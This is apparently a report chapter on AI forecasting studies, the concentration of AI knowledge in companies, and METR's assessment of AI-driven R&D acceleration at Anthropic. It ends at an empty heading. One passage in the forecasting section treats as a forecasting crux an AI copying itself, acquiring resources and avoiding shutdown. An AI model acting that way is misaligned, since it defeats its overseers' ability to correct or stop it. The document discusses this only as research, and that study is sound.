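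No systematic survey of this kind seems to be public. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. But the poll covered current work rather than the future, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. LEAP scores forecasts, but only 20 of the experts in its first rounds worked for leading AI companies, and all of them knew the institute would see their answers.

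## What changes people's forecasts

If experts could pass on their understanding of AI by explaining it, governments could catch up by listening to them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this by getting people who disagree about AI to argue and comparing their forecasts before and after. Its main tests concern the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, where disagreement is greatest. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, so the tests can show whether people changed their minds but not whether they were right to.

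### Four months of debate

In the XPT, teammates voted for each other's most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the results for AI in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the first, private forecasts, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

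Both groups' forecasts fell, so the superforecasters did not come closer to the experts' view. Karger thinks the experts may have been reacting to growing interest in AI safety at the time rather than to anything they heard in the tournament. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, their median could have fallen without anybody changing their mind.

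Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive followed a similar pattern. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the spread of superforecasters' dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of AI experts' dates grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so the 35% figure could easily be noise. The superforecasters came to agree more with each other, but their final median was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts.

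Karger saw people revise a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. Appeals to authority were less effective. When an expert relied on estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

Several participants blamed the format, in which teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users argued in comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by the time it came.

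*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Exponential growth looks almost flat at first, so people who sincerely disagree about 2100 may expect much the same from next year.

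Forecasts can also change a lot even when people learn nothing new about AI. The institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten other events, some of them very rare, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number.

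### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI read background material, debated online and talked on video calls (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

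The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, a development they would have heard about without the project.

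Each group could summarize the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed on a lot. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

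The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

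The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts. Consistent forecasts have to satisfy

*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* if *C*) + (1 − *P*(*C*)) × *P*(*U* if not *C*)

where *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event in the crux. Today's forecast is the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. These figures imply that they should lower their forecast only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, because they thought the answer that would raise their forecast tenfold was so unlikely.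 For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move the sceptics more than theoretical arguments. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities would do little to settle the question for either side. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests that there is surprising new evidence.

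A forecast may be too crude a measure of what people learn from such a project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said they had, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some of them had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and they counted this as progress even though neither side had won.

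### An hour with newcomers

People who know less about the subject change their forecasts more easily. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI could kill everyone. A moderator then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%.

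*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes in people's estimates by how much they already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The people who knew little also gained the most confidence in their answers.

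Soares co-wrote the paper, and the study had no comparison group. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may also feel some pressure to agree. Even so, the newcomers moved by an average of 12 percentage points after one hour, more than either side moved in eight weeks of the adversarial collaboration. This suggests that a short briefing can sway beginners, but a sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far the other way.

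### Evidence agreed on in advance

In 2025, METR and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what evidence would change their forecasts of AI R&D acceleration. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

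The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast it again, supposing that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which closed most of the gap. The formula for cruxes also shows that a superforecaster who gave both 8% and 18% could have thought there was at most a 44% chance of AI outperforming researchers on such projects, since 0.44 × 18% already makes up the whole 8%.

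If AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks, the participants' forecasts would have changed little, because many already expected this by 2027. Results on longer projects are therefore better evidence to show a doubter.

Although the superforecasters and experts agreed about the speed of AI, they disagreed about its consequences. METR also asked about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probabilities for these events were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

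The pilot had only 18 participants, so its results are only suggestive. It also recorded how people thought they would react. Someone who says they would take it seriously if AI completed month-long projects may find fault with the test once it does.

### How forecasts have moved since 2023

LEAP shows how people react to real events. In its first wave, in summer 2025, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The institute repeated the question in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

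| Mean forecast of AI's importance by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts halved in nine months without any organized debate, while the gap between experts and the public grew. These changes are small given that the record time horizon rose from about two hours to at least 12 over the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 respondents stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point. Many people evidently drew opposite conclusions from the same nine months, or were never very sure of their first answer.

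LEAP compares the same people, so its results can't come from a change in who was answering. The same is true of the AGI forecasts that well-known individuals have published since 2023. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, while Todd moved his earlier. In the first four months of 2026, those who revised their dates moved them earlier. The comparison is rough, because people define AGI differently and sometimes change their own definitions.

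These reversals are roughly what good forecasting should produce. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to bring their date forward should bring it forward now. If their date moves the same way year after year, they are probably reacting too slowly to new evidence.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, whose researchers include Kokotajlo and Lifland, published its largest sudden revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance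 that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The biggest single cause of the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

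They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI adds to their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the project's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

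These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since several rely on recent data about Anthropic. The authors warned that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They could not determine why their earlier model was wrong.

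The revision also depends on how much one trusts METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the true speed-up is 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone produced a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, the figure the authors used for the previous May.

Suppose METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to 0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25%. The authors raised theirs much further. They had other evidence, and it was reasonable to doubt a model that had made the speed-up look so unlikely. But the February date applies only if METR is about right.

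These authors had studied AI timelines for years and had already heard the arguments, but until then they had lacked a measurement from inside a company.

### Teaching an official

None of these studies was designed to test government officials. Most officials are probably closer to the Harvard newcomers than to the XPT's participants, so a briefing might change their views quickly. But the Harvard survey can't show that they would forecast better afterwards or that the change would last. The debates show how hard it is to move people who already have firm views, and few ministers could spare 80 hours for a similar debate. LEAP can show that people's views changed, but not which events or arguments changed them.

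The pilot's method would be the easiest for a government to copy. Before the next set of test results, officials could write down which result would make them change a policy, then check afterwards whether they changed it. A government could also test whether briefings improve forecasts by choosing at random which officials are briefed first and scoring everyone's forecasts a year later.

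## How far knowledge is concentrated in companies and cities

Aschenbrenner's figure of "perhaps a few hundred people" was a guess. Counting the people who understand where AI is heading would first require agreement on who counts as one, but we can estimate how many people might see the relevant facts, and we can find out where they work.

A few hundred looks low as a count of people with access. digidai's *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts Google DeepMind's staff at about 7,600. If one in 20 of them could see important unpublished results, that would be 380 people at one company. Many of the others presumably work on products or administration, and companies may share their results less widely than that. But the total across all the leading companies could stay at a few hundred only if each company kept its results from nearly all of its own staff.

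### Where the jobs and the models are

Job advertisements suggest only moderate concentration. *Mapping the AI economy* (Muro and Methkupally, 2025), a Brookings Institution study, found that the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 13% of AI-related job postings in the United States. According to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*, 30 metropolitan areas made up two-thirds of the country's AI job market. In 2023, Brookings found nearly a quarter of postings in the Bay Area, but it counted only generative AI jobs, so the later figure of 13% doesn't show that the work has spread out.

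*Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), from the property firm CBRE, has the newest count of workers with AI skills: nearly 99,000 in the Bay Area and nearly 68,000 in the New York area. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, although its total technology workforce has shrunk by 6% since 2022. Most of these AI workers don't train frontier models, and 300 insiders would be 0.3% of the Bay Area's AI-skilled workers.

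The leading models are much more concentrated than the jobs. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which Epoch AI picks because they advance the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. The list has 95 models from 2025. The table groups the main organizations by where they are headquartered.

| Headquarters | Organizations, with notable models in 2025 | Total |
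|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5), Meta (3), Nvidia (2) | 48 |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), Ant Group (1) | 16 |
| Beijing | Tsinghua University (4), ByteDance (3), Moonshot (3), Z.ai (3), Baidu (1) | 14 |
| Seoul | LG AI Research (4) | 4 |

The Bay Area therefore accounts for about half of the world's notable models and nearly all of the American ones. These totals are approximate, because a model made by two organizations may be counted twice and Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list. The report lists 50 models for the United States and 30 for China, while its web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35.

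London is missing from the table because the AI Index counts DeepMind's work as Google's. DeepMind began in London, so the city probably has many more insiders than the table suggests. They may be losing influence, though. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, after Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab to focus on science and long-term strategy.

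Chinese cities are a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's claim that most of the people who understand where AI is heading are in San Francisco and the AI labs he had in mind. Quartz, summarizing the AI Index, reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the Chinese figure leaves out government funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Engineers in Hangzhou and Beijing evidently know most of what it takes to build a model close to the best public ones, though they may know much less about what American companies have not released.

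### Industry and universities

Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models (91.6%). Universities alone made one, and companies and universities made five together. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made or helped make as many as 42.

Computing power is harder to assign to particular companies. The AI Index estimates that the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, after growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It breaks this total down by chip designer rather than by user. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the capacity, but Nvidia sells them to others. The models trained with the most computation all come from industry, though, so a professor who wants to know how such a training run behaves usually has to ask a company.

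New AI PhDs may be moving toward universities rather than companies. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that they "all entered academia". This presumably means that universities took the whole increase, not every graduate. If so, universities are keeping more people who could interpret the companies' results, but those people still can't see most of the results.

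### What keeps knowledge inside

Companies have become more secretive about how they build their models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to name its five largest sources of new data written by people "for safety and security reasons".

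Confidentiality also stops individuals from sharing what they know. One forecasting contestant, for example, skipped a question because they already knew GPT-4's score. A government that asked such a person for a forecast might get no answer, or one that left out the most useful fact.

Other knowledge stays inside companies because nobody has written it down. A paper describes the training method that worked, but usually not the methods that failed or the warning signs that made an engineer stop a run. New staff learn these things by working beside people who know them. This knowledge leaves a company mainly when employees leave, often for a competitor. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes top researchers switching between rival labs "at dizzying speed". This knowledge may therefore spread quickly among the leading companies without reaching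 anyone else.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Employees can use a model before the public can, and for a few models we know roughly how long before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023.

Google's Gemini 4 was faster. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google's parent Alphabet confirmed in July 2026 that it had begun pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model of the family on 30 September. If pre-training was still under way in July, Google's staff had the finished model for less than three months before the public heard of it. Selected users got access first, and *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) dates the Gemini 4 launches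 from 13 October, two weeks after the announcement.

Two cases can't establish an average, but they suggest a lag of a few months. Its importance depends on how fast AI is improving. If abilities double at a steady rate, then

lead of the internal model = 2^(lag / doubling time)

For METR's time horizon, doubling times of seven and four months, the older and more recent rates, give these leads:

| Lag | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
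|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Seven months | 2 times | 3.4 times |

If the best public model has a horizon of 12 hours, the faster doubling would put the best internal model at about 20 hours with a three-month lag and about 40 hours with a seven-month lag. Outsiders can calculate this gap, but they can't tell whether the newest internal model is still on the trend. Insiders therefore have the greatest advantage when progress suddenly speeds up or stalls, which is also when a government would most want to know.

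The calculation also assumes that the company eventually releases the model. If it never does, outsiders may not learn what the model could do unless the company lets them test it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in the spring of 2026, along with unpublished information such as how the companies used them. The people who know about unreleased models therefore now include some evaluators, but the companies choose which evaluators get access.

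### What outsiders cannot study

Companies still know more about their models than outsiders do after releasing them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of data that only the companies have: logs of what users ask and how models answer, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used to refine a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Academics can sometimes get access through a partnership, but often on condition that the company approves what they publish.

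Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Dividing credit for shared papers in proportion to each institution's authors, they counted 3,578 papers from the universities and 1,527 from the companies. But the companies' papers averaged about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, and Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. Other researchers build on what the companies choose to publish, so a company that stops publishing on a subject can slow research elsewhere.

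Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks from models in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publicize harm from its own product. But universities, which don't have that incentive, devoted only 6% of their papers to these risks. Their low share could reflect a lack of data, or a preference, shared with company researchers, for problems they can study without following real users. Access to the logs would help only academics who wanted to do such work.

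Some people in the field fear that the gap will widen. On 30 June 2026, researchers and executives gathered in San Francisco for Open Frontier, a one-day meeting organized by Andy Konwinski's Laude Institute. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports widespread concern that too much talent, computing power and data was collecting in a few closed labs. Konwinski told the meeting that the frontier would close "through a series of decisions" by people in the room. The guests' agreement is not surprising, since the event favoured open research. People who believe that the companies are hoarding knowledge need not accept the companies' view of what comes next, and Heath's notes also record a view at the meeting that AGI is overhyped.

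### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can test a model as soon as they can use it. Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 on its index of AI ability on the day Google announced the model (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. METR, by contrast, warns that it may not have a result for some time after a release and that it skips some models.

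Epoch AI can estimate how much computation went into a model even if the company won't say. One method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Another method uses the model's design:

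operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Both methods give similar answers here, so the estimate is probably sound.

But the second method needs figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing. When neither method works, Epoch AI can infer a model's training computation from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose computation is known. These estimates can fill gaps in a chart, but using them as evidence of how much extra computation improves scores would be circular. Outside measurement still works, but it partly depends on information that the companies can withhold.

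Anyone can use this public data to estimate how fast time horizons are growing. The post *METR Time Horizons* used METR's results to estimate that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and gave a median of three years until AGI. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The date of that slowdown depends on how the companies divide their spending, which they know and outsiders have to guess.

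The readers who answered AI Digest's survey also forecast well, whereas company leaders have a mixed record despite their access.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Even people with inside access to the same company can give different accounts of what is happening there. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* reported the finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that AI was automating some of the work but people remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International explains the term here as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors.

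The two statements may both be true. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 20 spent writing code and the rest spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the project takes 84 days, which is only about 1.2 times as fast overall. Even if coding were instant, the project would take 80 days. A manager could therefore truthfully call AI a major factor in how the lab works even if a colleague who timed whole projects found little change.

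Less charitably, the company may have been addressing regulators in the report and investors in the interview. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Redwood Research advises trusting formal documents over interviews, which favours the October finding, but that finding could have gone out of date.

Anthropic concluded from its own unpublished data that AI was already accelerating AI development. This doesn't contradict Google's report, because the companies may be at different stages. But it shows a limit to inside access, since an engineer at Anthropic can see Anthropic's data but not Google's. Even someone who saw both might not know what to conclude. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which describes a workshop on automating AI research, reports that some observers take AI's growing role in the companies' research as a sign that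 full automation is coming, while others looking at the same developments do not.

Better measurement would help, but measuring is getting harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes any study that times individual tasks harder to interpret. If a programmer runs three tasks at once and finishes them all in three hours, each task took three hours by the clock but an average of only one hour of the programmer's own time.

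### Concentrated facts, uncertain foresight

The figures on models, disclosure and release dates show that a few companies hold most of the important facts. They can't show that people at those companies are also the best at predicting what will happen, because counts of models or employees don't measure foresight. Google's return to the front in September 2026 shows how having the facts and predicting well don't always go together.

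In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that some of Google's AI staff were burnt out from feeling one step behind competitors. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). Gemini 4 was already in training at the time, and within two months it had matched OpenAI's best model on Artificial Analysis' index.

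The staff may have been right about the models they had at the time, and most of them were probably not trying to forecast. But working at Google had not made them confident of a recovery. FutureSearch had no inside access and saw the same poor results as everyone else, with Google's best models about 15 points behind the leaders. It also checked Google's earlier launches and found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both gone straight to first place on the index. It therefore warned that Google had a strong record of leapfrogging competitors with each new generation.

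## METR's inspection of Anthropic and Parliament's request for the evidence

For eleven weeks in 2026, Anthropic let a few people from METR see much of what normally only its own staff can see, so that METR could study how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR calls this a high-access assessment, meaning that evaluators work from a company's unpublished data and interview its employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November but had to leave out most of the evidence behind them. By the end of the month, a committee of the British Parliament had asked for that evidence.

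### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it studied, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

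Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, singles out the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to models, because these let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

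METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens for running the company's models and used most of the tokens for data analysis. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations. It therefore had no fee to lose by criticizing Anthropic, but it needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

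METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended heavily on it. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken the published evidence for METR's whole case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept a similar power over redactions in an arrangement it announced in October, which gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools.

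Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but outsiders still can't verify the split.

### Twice the earlier rate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

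The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. In simplified form, it assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

where *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

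METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that this interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include.

It also leaves out the choice of scale, which affects how much progress appears to have sped up. Suppose a test has 100 questions in order of difficulty. A company's best model could answer the first 40 two years ago, the first 60 a year ago and the first 80 today. If difficulty rises evenly, progress has not sped up. If the steps between questions are twice as big after the 60th, progress was twice as fast in the second year. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives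 fitted the data about equally well.

The benchmarks are also getting too easy. By the formula above, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions could create or hide a large gain. This problem is worst for the newest models, whose scores are needed to tell whether progress has sped up.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure is presumably the misleading one.

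The unreleased models changed the interpretation of the estimate more than the estimate itself. Mowshowitz puts the previous estimate, from a document Anthropic published with one of its models, at about 1.7. The newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible, whereas someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate.

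The published evidence therefore makes some acceleration likely but leaves its size very uncertain. METR's judgement that progress had about doubled also relied on evidence it could not publish.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which the AI Futures Project used when it moved its forecasts earlier. The two results are close, but the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind it.

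METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

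In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be true even if progress only doubled.

Progress comes from extra training computation as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, then

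algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, labour has to increase four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and estimates a roughly tenfold increase, close to what the staff reported. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and because both figures are so rough, their agreement only weakly supports either.

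The obvious objection is that Anthropic may not have held its computing power for experiments to the old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more, since otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

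Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays on trend, but only twice as much if the company also doubles the computing power. In the second case, the added labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast and the added computing power makes it 1.37 times as fast, which together double the rate. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

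METR could reply that if the company bought more chips because of AI, AI should get credit for the progress that comes from them. That is partly a dispute about words, but it affects policy. If much of the progress comes from extra computing power for experiments, a government could slow progress by limiting that computing power, which is the kind of regulation Tadepalli thinks this analysis favours.

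METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. This may be the most serious omission for anyone forecasting 2027, because those details bear on whether progress will settle at twice the old rate or keep getting faster.

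### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

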